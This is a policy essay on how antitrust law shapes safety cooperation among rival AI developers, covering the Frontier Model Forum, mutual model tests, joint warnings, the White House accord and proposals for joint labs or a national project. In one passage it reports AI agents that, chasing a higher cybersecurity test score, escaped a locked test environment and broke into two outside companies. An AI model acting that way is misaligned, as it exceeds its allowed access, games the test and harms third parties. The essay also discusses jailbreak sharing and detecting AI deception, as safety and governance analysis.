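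**Agency guidance** would be quicker because it would not require Congress to act. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead suggested that the Justice Department and the FTC announce that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. A business review letter could give the laboratory a more specific answer before its members spent $150 million. That answer would have a good chance of being favourable, since the plan leaves all three members free to compete.

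ITIF wants the agencies to start with the information-sharing safety zone they published for health care in 1996, and then widen it. Its proposal would give more protection to data that companies had combined, anonymized or delayed before sharing. That would suit a yearly comparison of test results better than a warning about a new danger, which has to be specific and prompt.

Guidance would do little to protect the pause. The agencies could explain when they would apply the rule of reason to a pause, as Felstead proposes, but they could not overrule *Professional Engineers* or stop subscribers from suing. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, wants the agencies to look more favourably on cooperation. It told them to ask whether a collaboration harms consumers, for instance by restricting output or suppressing innovation, and not merely whether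 competitors are coordinating. The pause would probably fail that test, although the laboratory would do well under it.

**Leaving the law alone** has more appeal than people who worry about safety may think. The developers could register their laboratory and start work under existing law. Companies can also do a good deal without any agreement, as Anthropic did when it promised to admit outside evaluators. Current law makes it expensive for companies to use shared research to delay something that protects the public, as American carmakers allegedly did in the 1950s and 1960s.

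The pause would remain very legally risky, and defenders of the current law can reasonably argue that it should. Three companies that answer mainly to their investors have no obvious right to set the pace of a technology for everyone else. But if the danger is real and no government acts, each developer must either stop alone or continue work it considers unsafe.

Public regulation avoids this choice. Felstead explains that if a statute required developers to stop when their models crossed a specified threshold, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. A statute would also bind companies that refused to join a private agreement.

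Another question is who should have the power to decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it. The Buist plaintiffs say they object to a private deal, but not to the companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

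Amodei has since put more emphasis on legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pace frontier progress more generally. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", so his proposal was looser than the pause in this example.

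The laboratory needs no government order, so regulation would make little difference to it, although regulators might use its results to write better tests. Regulation suits the pause much better, but Felstead thought in June that Congress was unlikely to act soon, Trump rejected calls for regulation in September, and an American law would not stop developers abroad. Antitrust law generally leaves rivals free to lobby together for such a law, although the carmakers gave up part of that freedom in their 1969 settlement.

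## What rival AI developers already do together

The leading American developers cooperate on safety despite fear of antitrust suits. They have run a joint organisation since 2023, tested one another's models and issued warnings together. Some companies have gone further and begun to build models together, but none of the leading developers has done so.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. US tax law treats it as a trade association, but it does not lobby, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. Its members fund it through fees. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025 (Frontier Model Forum, *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, 2025), less than SEMATECH spent in a week.

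Each member has one seat on the board. In 2025 people who work on policy held most of the seats, including OpenAI's head of national security policy and Anthropic's head of global affairs. The Forum has no laboratory, so it needs nothing like SEMATECH's technical boards. It brings together experts from inside and outside the member companies to write guidance. In May 2025 the Forum described an emerging agreement among the companies on a biosafety threshold, the point at which a model's knowledge of biology may call for further tests or stronger safeguards.

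A company can join the Forum if it has the resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, a record of safety work, and a clear intention to contribute. The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a developer can be most of a year behind the leader and still qualify. The six members in 2025 did not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

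The Forum comes closest to shared research with the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million fund that its four founding companies set up with several philanthropic donors. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One recipient, SecureBio, wrote a test of 322 questions, many with photographs from real experiments, to measure how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use it. As with the drug companies' map of human DNA, the companies paid outsiders to produce something every member could use, and none had to reveal its own methods.

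### What members tell one another

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as a jailbreak, which is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats from people trying to gain access to models or tamper with them
- "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or act without human control

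The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and information about security flaws. The Forum also used this material to write guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The update doesn't state how many warnings members shared or give an example of a company fixing a flaw because another had reported it, so outsiders cannot tell whether members share a few warnings a year or several a day.

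None of the three categories covers training methods, release plans or model weights. The agreement is also voluntary, so a member could read everyone else's warnings and send none. Free riding should be less of a problem here than in the economists' voluntary laboratory. A company that has already found a jailbreak can share it with very little effort, and it may gain if a rival avoids a disaster that would bring strict regulation on the whole industry. But a company may hesitate to report a weakness that would embarrass it or could be used against it in court.

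Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer legal protections to encourage sharing. It distinguishes voluntary sharing, which can be informal and continuous, from formal incident reports. For example, a developer might voluntarily brief a government agency on early results from its own tests before anything has gone wrong. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a hearing in June that the private channel operates alongside the Forum's published reports.

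The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. SEMATECH withheld results from outsiders for a time to give companies a reason to pay for membership. A safety body has less reason to do that, because an accident at an outside company that never received a warning can also hurt its members.

### A common interest in stopping distillation

Members also use the Forum's channel to protect their businesses. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about distillation by Chinese competitors. All three prohibit customers from training competing models on their models' answers.

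A developer can see only what happens on its own service. A customer it blocks can open accounts with a rival, which then has to discover the same pattern of misuse itself. If the first developer describes what the suspicious accounts had in common, the rival can look for those traits immediately. The rival learns something about the attacker but almost nothing about how the first developer trains its models.

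All three lose money when an outsider copies their work. US officials estimate that this copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profits, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026). Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) reports that the companies also worry that imitations of their models could threaten national security. The security concern may be sincere, but the lost profits would probably have been enough to bring them together.

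In the two-firm model's terms, the three companies are cooperating to reduce the spillover to outsiders. Unlike SEMATECH's members, who pooled research so they could all learn more, these companies pool information to limit what others learn from them. Their success is therefore weak evidence about whether they would teach one another anything valuable. The cooperation also carries some antitrust risk. A company that decides for itself which accounts to close is defending its own service, but if the companies decided together which customers to refuse, a competitor could argue that they were shutting it out of the market.

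### Testing a rival's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results on the same day in August. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that they looked for misalignment, meaning behaviour a model's developer does not want, and for a tendency to make up facts. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

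The public could already use all of these models. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have blocked the other's tests, but neither shared its model weights or explained its training. The testers sent prompts and studied the answers, much as any customer could.

The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports mixed results. Anthropic found that o3, an OpenAI model built to reason at length before answering, was better aligned than Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse when testers pretended to be people planning harm. Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

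A company that tests a competitor's models has a motive to make them look bad, so Anthropic's praise for o3 is more convincing than its criticism of the other two models. The exchange also gave each company some protection from unfair criticism, since each was about to publish findings about the other's models.

The published results cover a single round, and both companies have since replaced every model in it. Such testing would have to happen before each major release to affect what reaches the public, so a company would have to show a rival its unreleased products. That is a much bigger concession than giving access to a model already on sale. Relations were not especially warm even in 2025, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude that summer. It accused OpenAI's staff of breaking the terms of service, but said that access for safety testing would continue.

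Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may soon have a permanent body for common tests. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they were planning a standards organisation without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had first wanted federal oversight. Their model is FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. But a federal agency supervises FINRA, and the law requires most brokers to be members. An AI body without federal supervision or compulsory membership could write good tests, but a company that disliked the results could leave.

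Rivals have found it easier to agree on how their products connect to other software. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), launched in December 2025, had 305 members by October. It maintains open standards for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as retrieving data or making payments. Anthropic and OpenAI both contributed to it at launch. Shared standards, like the carmakers' standard filler opening for AdBlue tanks, leave companies free to compete on quality.

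### Joint warnings

In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies published an open letter about cyberattacks that use AI. They warned that organisations such as hospitals and water companies had only months to strengthen their defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in several cryptographic methods that keep online communication secure. These pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards that the US government wants everyone to adopt. The companies had already told the government. They said they would not publish their methods and were moving their own systems to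 the newer standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) calls this a rare joint statement, but the two companies made their discoveries separately, and the statement does not mention either one sharing its methods with the other. They coordinated what to tell the public, in close consultation with the government.

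Duplicating the work was useful here, even though combining the two laboratories' efforts might have saved money. Two teams found such weaknesses independently within a few months, so a third team, perhaps a hostile one, could plausibly do so as well. That evidence strengthens the case for replacing the old cryptography quickly, and a single joint laboratory could not have provided it.

### Promises about safety and pace

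Six companies made a broader set of commitments at the White House on 29 September 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed what Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call by its official name, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it too. The accord is voluntary, though its supporters describe it as "morally binding". It asks each company for four layers of control, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) sets out:

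1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports.

The accord is a set of parallel promises that each signatory can keep without working with the others. It states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and each company's auditor reports to that company's board. The four layers do not limit how fast a company may develop new models, although several executives had called for slower progress earlier that month.

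The six later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and set January dates for standards on internal controls and for board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Outsiders will be able to compare the companies if they all adopt the same standards, and the accord will start to resemble a common test. If each company writes its own, a good audit may show only that its standards were easy to meet.

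Employees have been more willing than their companies to discuss slowing down. By late July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number later passed 1,200. The signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, warned that AI companies could be close to automating their own research and that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

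The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, though they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing these tools before the government gets involved. In September, Amodei went further and proposed limits on progress. The employees' statement does not commit any company to anything, but it may have made his proposal easier to put forward, because each chief executive could see that senior people at rival companies shared the concern.

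### Coalitions that build models

Some companies build models together. In March 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced the Nemotron Coalition. The eight founding partners were Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Mistral AI, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines. Nvidia and the French developer Mistral planned first to train a model on Nvidia's computers and release it openly. Nvidia would then base its next Nemotron models on it. Other partners were to contribute expertise and data, including tests drawn from how their customers use AI.

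This meets the definition of a jointly built model, but it would count as joint frontier development only if the model came close to the best closed models, which a launch announcement can't establish.

Nvidia has the most control, since it supplies the computing power and gives its name to the models that follow. It also has a reason to give the result away, because companies that run open models need chips. Most of its partners are in a different business. Cursor sells a tool for programmers and Perplexity sells an AI search service, so both use models as an input. A good open model helps them as a better etching machine helped the members of SEMATECH. Mistral and Thinking Machines compete more directly with Nvidia's own models, but Nvidia earns most of its money from hardware.

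IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in 2023 with universities and other companies. It has a similar plan, Project Tapestry, in which many organisations would contribute to an open model. Co-founding the alliance did not oblige Meta to pool its most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not help found either group.

An open release also removes one of the hardest problems in a joint project, which is deciding who keeps the weights when a partner leaves, because everyone already has them. Releasing weights openly would be expensive for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because they sell access to models that nobody else can run.

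### How deep the cooperation goes

| Form of cooperation | Examples | Do leading developers take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Forum guidance, August letter on cyberattacks | Yes |
| Exchanging warnings | Forum agreement, distillation; the cryptography statement is a joint public warning | Yes |
| Common tests and standards | Mutual tests of 2025, agent standards, planned standards body | Yes |
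| Shared research | AI Safety Fund | Yes, by paying outsiders |
| Shared infrastructure | Data centres that one company rents from another | Only as landlord and tenant |
| One jointly built product | Nemotron Coalition, Project Tapestry | No |
| Promises without shared work | White House accord | Yes |
| Calls for tools to slow down | *Pacing the Frontier* | Employees only |

The leading developers cooperate on matters that reveal little about how they make their models, and they spend very little on the cooperation. None of them has given a rival its core training methods or the weights of its best model under these arrangements.

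Two kinds of sharing outside these arrangements go that far. Microsoft obtained rights to use OpenAI's models and research in return for billions of dollars and a great deal of computing power. The deal began as one between a developer and its supplier, but the two later became rivals, and Microsoft now trains general-purpose models of its own. The Chinese developers that release their model weights also often publish papers explaining how they trained the models. They do this without a consortium or a promise of anything in return.

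It is hard to say whether law or commercial interest keeps the leading American developers from cooperating more closely, because the kinds of cooperation that least threaten their business are also mostly the safest legally. The chip makers in SEMATECH had registered under the 1984 research law and had public money, yet they still would not show one another how they made their chips. An antitrust exemption might therefore lead AI developers to share more warnings and tests while keeping their training methods as secret as before.

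## Proposals for joint development by several companies

Some people want the leading AI developers to go beyond warnings and common tests. The companies could share a laboratory or computers, or merge their work into a single project. SEMATECH is an encouraging precedent only if the developers are in much the same position as the chip makers were.

### How far the comparison with chips holds

SEMATECH's members were losing customers to Japanese firms, which gave each of them a reason to help the others. American AI developers have an outside rival too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that American companies and policymakers feared that slowing down alone would hand China the lead. But the American developers are still ahead, and their closest competitors are one another. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI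 companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported in September that Altman wanted the industry to put egos and competition aside to deal with safety risks. By October he was telling his staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). A foreign rival also gives companies a stronger reason to share advances in capability than advances in safety.

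The developers share suppliers, but these differ from the ones SEMATECH helped. Felstead points out that TSMC of Taiwan has a near monopoly on advanced chips, and that ASML has an even stronger one on the machines that print them. Many of SEMATECH's suppliers were small firms that needed their customers' money and engineers, whereas TSMC and ASML need neither. AI developers who approached them together would probably be asking for lower prices or earlier delivery. Firms that write safety tests or protect data centres from intruders are more like the suppliers SEMATECH helped.

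AI research can be only partly separated from the products. Developers can share a test or a filter, much as chip makers shared what they knew about an etching machine. But AI now does a good deal of the research. Axios reports that by June Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code. Unlike an etching machine, a better model helps its owner design the next one. To work as fast as its members, a joint laboratory would need their best models, which are the products they compete to sell.

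The comparison looks strongest on duplicated costs, because the sums are so large. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) puts capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is roughly $740 billion. SEMATECH's $200 million a year would be about $500 million in today's money, which is what these four companies together spend every six hours.

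However, the two figures cover different things. Capital spending covers land, buildings, power equipment and chips. It includes data centres for ordinary cloud customers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses, but leaves out researchers' salaries. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, although they rent much of their computing power from companies that are. SEMATECH's research budget paid for engineers, test machines and projects with suppliers, but not for the factories where members made their chips.

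Pooling would also save less than the AI figures suggest. SEMATECH could test a machine once and fourteen companies could use the results. But two developers that each need 100,000 chips to serve their customers still need 200,000 if they share a building. They would save mainly on experiments, including failed ones, and nobody outside the companies knows how much those cost.

Leakage is probably faster in AI. SEMATECH could attract members with a head start of six to nine months on new equipment, but an AI developer that hears of a good training method may be able to try it within days on computers it already has. Whoever steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights.

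In the economic models, fast leakage of results strengthens the case for funding research jointly, since a firm can't keep the benefits to itself. It also means a consortium can offer its members little that outsiders won't soon have. That is a serious problem for capabilities research but a much smaller one for safety research, because members are safer if outsiders use it too.

### A decisive lead, and harm to outsiders

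A chip maker with a better process won customers until its rivals caught up, but some AI developers think a lead in their industry could become permanent. Altman described this to his staff in October as one of three "endgames" for AI, and called it terrible. In this scenario, a self-improving system makes one company so rich and powerful that it can "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips AI runs on.

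Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rival and its models make its research 50 percent faster. Over the next year it does 18 months of work while its rival does 12, so its lead doubles to a year. Nobody knows whether this would happen in practice, since rivals can copy ideas and distil models. But partners who think it possible have a strong reason to hold back their best work as they get closer to the goal.

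The prospect of a decisive lead also weakens one of the best safeguards against cheating. Companies in Japan's VLSI Project behaved well partly because they expected to need one another and the ministry in later projects. An AI developer that expects to dominate the industry after a joint project has much less reason to fear being left out of the next one.

The other difference is that AI can hurt people outside the industry. When SEMATECH wasted money, its members and American taxpayers paid. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents, trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Neither company had any say in how OpenAI ran the test. SEMATECH could reasonably let its members fill every voting seat on its board, but a board made up only of AI developers would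 leave out many of the people at risk.

### Four proposals

The table compares four proposals. The second and third are for joint safety work. Only the first and fourth could lead to joint frontier development.

| Proposal | Who decides | What companies disclose | How partners enforce contributions | Is it lawful in the US? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival | OpenAI, then both companies | Left to a later agreement | No enforcement | Doubtful |
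| Joint safety laboratory | A board that the members appoint | Safety findings | By contract for money, with difficulty for ideas | Probably |
| Shared computing and testing | The operator and its board | Models, or access to them | By metering computer time | Probably, if smaller rivals can use it |
| One national project | The government | Almost everything | By legal compulsion | Contested without a new law |

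### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. A typical trigger for the promise would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

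The promise applies when a race is most dangerous. A leader whose closest competitor stops competing can spend more time on testing. The competitor's computers and safety researchers also go toward the system that matters most, instead of a similar one finished slightly later.

The main objection is that OpenAI alone would decide whether the conditions had been met. It could conclude that the rival did not share its values or had only a 40 percent chance of success. To estimate that chance, it would need to see the rival's unreleased work, which the rival would be foolish to show to a competitor that might not keep its word. Felstead complains that the charter sets no measurable criteria, and that OpenAI therefore could not even be accused of changing them.

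No outsider could easily force OpenAI to act, either. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the eleven directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, also sit on the company's board. Most of the people who would have to choose the mission over the business therefore have duties to both.

Keeping the promise might also be illegal. Felstead explains that OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But it could hardly assist another developer without that developer's consent, and if two rivals agree that one will withdraw its product, they may be restricting output in violation of the Sherman Act.

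OpenAI now seems to have dropped the idea. Altman (2026) did not repeat the promise in *Our principles*, which set out the company's new operating principles in April. He wrote that OpenAI expected to collaborate at times with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could cover joint research or a pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to stepping aside. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, takes the omission to mean that the company will no longer step aside. Altman did not announce that the promise was over or explain its omission, although in the same document he promised to be open about how and why the principles change.

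OpenAI has a respectable reason to abandon the idea of combining efforts with a rival. Two leading developers working together are more likely to gain a decisive lead over everyone else, and Altman's new principles warn against leaving superintelligence in the hands of a few companies. OpenAI also has an equally obvious commercial reason. In 2018 it was a research organisation with little to lose, but now it would be giving up a huge business.

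### A joint safety laboratory

A more modest plan is for several developers to pay for one laboratory that works only on safety, while they go on building and selling their own models.

Felstead argues that companies can achieve more by working together directly than through an intermediary such as the Frontier Model Forum. He says they can make binding commitments, exchange technical skills, and catch dangers that researchers at a single company miss because they think alike. He also expects each company to become invested in the others' safety. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has compared such cooperation to aviation, where companies have long helped one another prevent accidents, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026).

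Money should not be an obstacle, since a laboratory that cost $150 million a year would need about 0.02 percent of the four technology companies' capital spending. Persuading members to share their best results would be much harder. OpenAI and Anthropic had trouble agreeing even to test each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September that they had come close to a deal. Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that they got as far as contracts before the plan fell through.

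### An example: one member keeps its best result

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, set up a laboratory to detect deception by AI models. The names, rules and figures are invented, though several rules follow SEMATECH's.

| Matter | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Dues | $50 million a year from each member, for at least three years |
| Staff | 120 researchers: 60 permanent, and 20 on loan from each member for up to two years |
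| Board | One seat for each member and two for outsiders; a majority chooses the projects |
| The laboratory's inventions | The laboratory owns them, and members use them free of charge |
| Members' own inventions | The inventor keeps ownership but must share any better detection method within 30 days |
| Exempt secrets | Members need not reveal how they train their models, or on what data |
| Penalty for withholding | One year's dues |
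| Leaving | Two years' notice |

The members would also need a deadline for urgent warnings. An alliance of more than 100 organisations has proposed a shared system for reporting incidents with AI agents, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Participants would have to pass on what they knew within fixed times, such as 72 hours for telling customers. The three developers could adopt the same 72-hour limit for telling one another about a dangerous flaw.

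The laboratory starts well. Its researchers write a test of 1,000 conversations in which a model has lied, and their best detector catches 600 of the lies. In January of the second year, a team at Birch's own offices builds a detector that catches 900. The team trained it on private records of how Birch's models had learned to deceive.

Birch is supposed to share the detector by February. But its managers think that banks and hospitals will pay more for a model with a better record of honesty, and expect a year's head start to bring in an extra $100 million of profit. The agreement lets members keep their training data secret, an exemption that persuaded Birch to join. Birch's lawyers now use it as an excuse not to share the detector, arguing that rivals who studied the detector could work out what was in the training records.

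Birch tells its 20 researchers at the laboratory to say nothing. The laboratory spends $30 million that year on an approach that Birch already knows is a dead end. Alder and Cedar release new models with the weaker detector, so they miss about 300 more lies in every 1,000 than they would have with Birch's.

The penalty is far too small to prevent this. If Alder and Cedar have a one-in-four chance of finding out, the expected cost to Birch is a quarter of $50 million, or $12.5 million, against a gain of $100 million. The penalty would have to be more than $400 million, or eight years' dues, to make withholding unprofitable. If an auditor could inspect every member's safety research and had an 80 percent chance of finding such a result, a penalty of just over $125 million would be enough. A good auditor is therefore more useful than a contract with harsh penalties, though the members would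 have to trust the auditor with secrets they won't show one another.

In October Birch launches its new model and advertises its honesty. Alder and Cedar soon guess the reason. They can't prove Birch broke the agreement, because the exemption is vague, but they can copy its behaviour. Alder recalls its five best researchers and sends less experienced people instead. Cedar starts classifying its own discoveries as training secrets. All three companies still pay their dues on time, and the laboratory still has 120 researchers, but it now works mainly on problems its members don't care about.

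The other members could expel Birch, but they would lose a third of the budget and the chance to test Birch's models. They would also have to decide whether to keep warning Birch about dangerous flaws. Exclusion is a sensible punishment in a chip consortium, since only the excluded company suffers. If a safety laboratory stops sending warnings to a former member, that company's customers and even strangers may suffer too. It would be better to take away Birch's vote or its money and keep sending the warnings.

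A ban on private research into deception would not be a good solution either. Birch would have no better result to hide, but the ban would restrict what members do outside the venture, and the research law generally doesn't protect such restrictions. It would also end the competition that produced the better detector.

The laboratory could instead let Birch share the detector's benefits without revealing the training records. Birch would install the detector on a locked computer at the laboratory, where Alder and Cedar could submit conversations and get back only a verdict on each. Birch would then have no excuse for withholding the detector, but it would still have a motive, because sharing would lose it its $100 million advantage.

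Alder and Cedar could offer to pay Birch to share the detector. Suppose it is worth only $40 million to each of them, because competition would pass some of the benefit on to their customers. They would pay at most $80 million between them, and Birch would refuse because it needs at least $100 million. If fewer deceptive models would also spare the public $50 million in harm, sharing is worth a total of $130 million and ought to go ahead, but somebody has to pay at least another $20 million on the public's behalf. The government could add that sum, as it matched companies' dues at SEMATECH, or it could require every developer to use the best available detector.

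### Shared computers and test sites

Developers could also share equipment. Several companies would pay for a pool of chips that each could use for its own safety experiments. Felstead argues that tests would run faster, smaller companies could afford them, and safety teams would no longer have to wait while their colleagues used all the computers to train the next model.

Contributions are much easier to enforce here than in a laboratory, because the operator can count the hours that each company pays for and uses. But if Birch gets $50 million worth of computer time from the pool, it may move $50 million worth of its own chips from safety tests to training. The pool would then have sped up the race without adding any safety work. The partners could require each company to maintain its own safety spending, but only an auditor with access to the company's accounts could check whether it did.

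The operator would also need rules about secrecy. If rivals saw that a company had booked an unusually large test for March, they could infer that it had a new model nearly ready. A neutral operator could keep the schedule secret, much as the national laboratories kept EUV LLC's partners out of one another's factories. Testing a model's internals requires access to its weights, so a theft from a shared site could expose several companies' models at once.

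Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may eventually share a test site. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that their planned standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside tests of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Its organisers had not decided whether the body should run tests itself. A centre in the US Commerce Department already tests some models, but some of the organisers doubted that the centre had the resources to keep up.

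Membership is the harder antitrust question. The organisers did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, though they might later. Some people in the industry fear that the body will become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models, who may have no part in writing the standards. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public worry. A test site that any developer could use at cost would be easier to defend in court and would catch more of the dangerous models.

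### One national project

The most drastic proposal is for the US government to bring frontier development into a single project under its own control. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether this would be wise. She asks how to make such a project less dangerous if it happens, and recommends seven safeguards:

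1. Technical staff report on dangerous abilities at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list.
2. Both engineers and leaders can stop work in an emergency. Each new stage begins only after the project has made a positive case that it is safe.
3. Congress gives a board of technical experts binding power to approve or reject important steps, such as training a new model.
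4. Internal auditors examine how the project handles risk, and a separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe at every checkpoint.
5. A geopolitics division follows other countries' progress and plans for crises such as stolen weights, a military threat or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
6. Another team develops ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI, perhaps with controls built into the chips.
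7. The project sets limits on how far AI systems may speed up AI research, and plans how to use them for safety work.

Some of these safeguards would force the government to choose among the companies' existing practices. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's safety rules called for new tests each time "effective compute" doubled. This measure combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. If a project's effective compute grew 64-fold, OpenAI's rule would require six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two.

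She suggests modeling the system for urgent reports on one that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. She also wants staff to be able to dispute a decision anonymously through a representative and get an answer.

The board matters most, because reports and audits achieve little if nobody has the power to act on them. A board with authority from Congress would be harder to remove than Natcast was, but a president who wanted to move quickly could still appoint members who approve everything.

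The companies would have to disclose more to this project than to any other, including their training methods and weights. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president could leave them no choice by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government control the supply of essential materials and require companies to accept contracts for national defence. If the government took most of the available computing power, it could in effect ban frontier training anywhere else without formally nationalising a company. She notes that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

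Free riding would take a different form in a compulsory project. A company that must hand over its work can't free ride by staying out, but it is easier to compel companies by law than to compel their employees. MCC could not persuade its members to lend their best researchers. In a compulsory project, many of the best researchers might resign.

### One project or several

Supporters of a single project can argue that, without a domestic rival, it would have less reason to cut its tests short and could stop without losing ground at home. They also have an economic argument. Felstead cites a RAND finding that the market for general-purpose models has some features of a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Training a model is very expensive, but each extra copy costs almost nothing.

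The strongest argument against joint development is that it could concentrate power. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* defended competition partly because it helps prevent this. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Whoever controlled the only frontier project would have the decisive lead that Altman described. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, and gives this as a reason for several democracies to share in the project.

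Separate teams also catch mistakes, and they can give independent evidence of a danger, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with old cryptography. Researchers in a single project would tend to share the same tools and assumptions, and if a safety method failed, it would fail everywhere at once. An American project might also make the race with China worse, because the Chinese government would probably respond if the United States nationalised the work.

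Altman has moved away from the idea of a merger since OpenAI's 2018 promise. Of the three endgames he has described, he reportedly favours an international inspector modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He prefers this to what he called the "Demis plan", after the head of Google DeepMind, in which the main developers would merge or channel their research through one international body.

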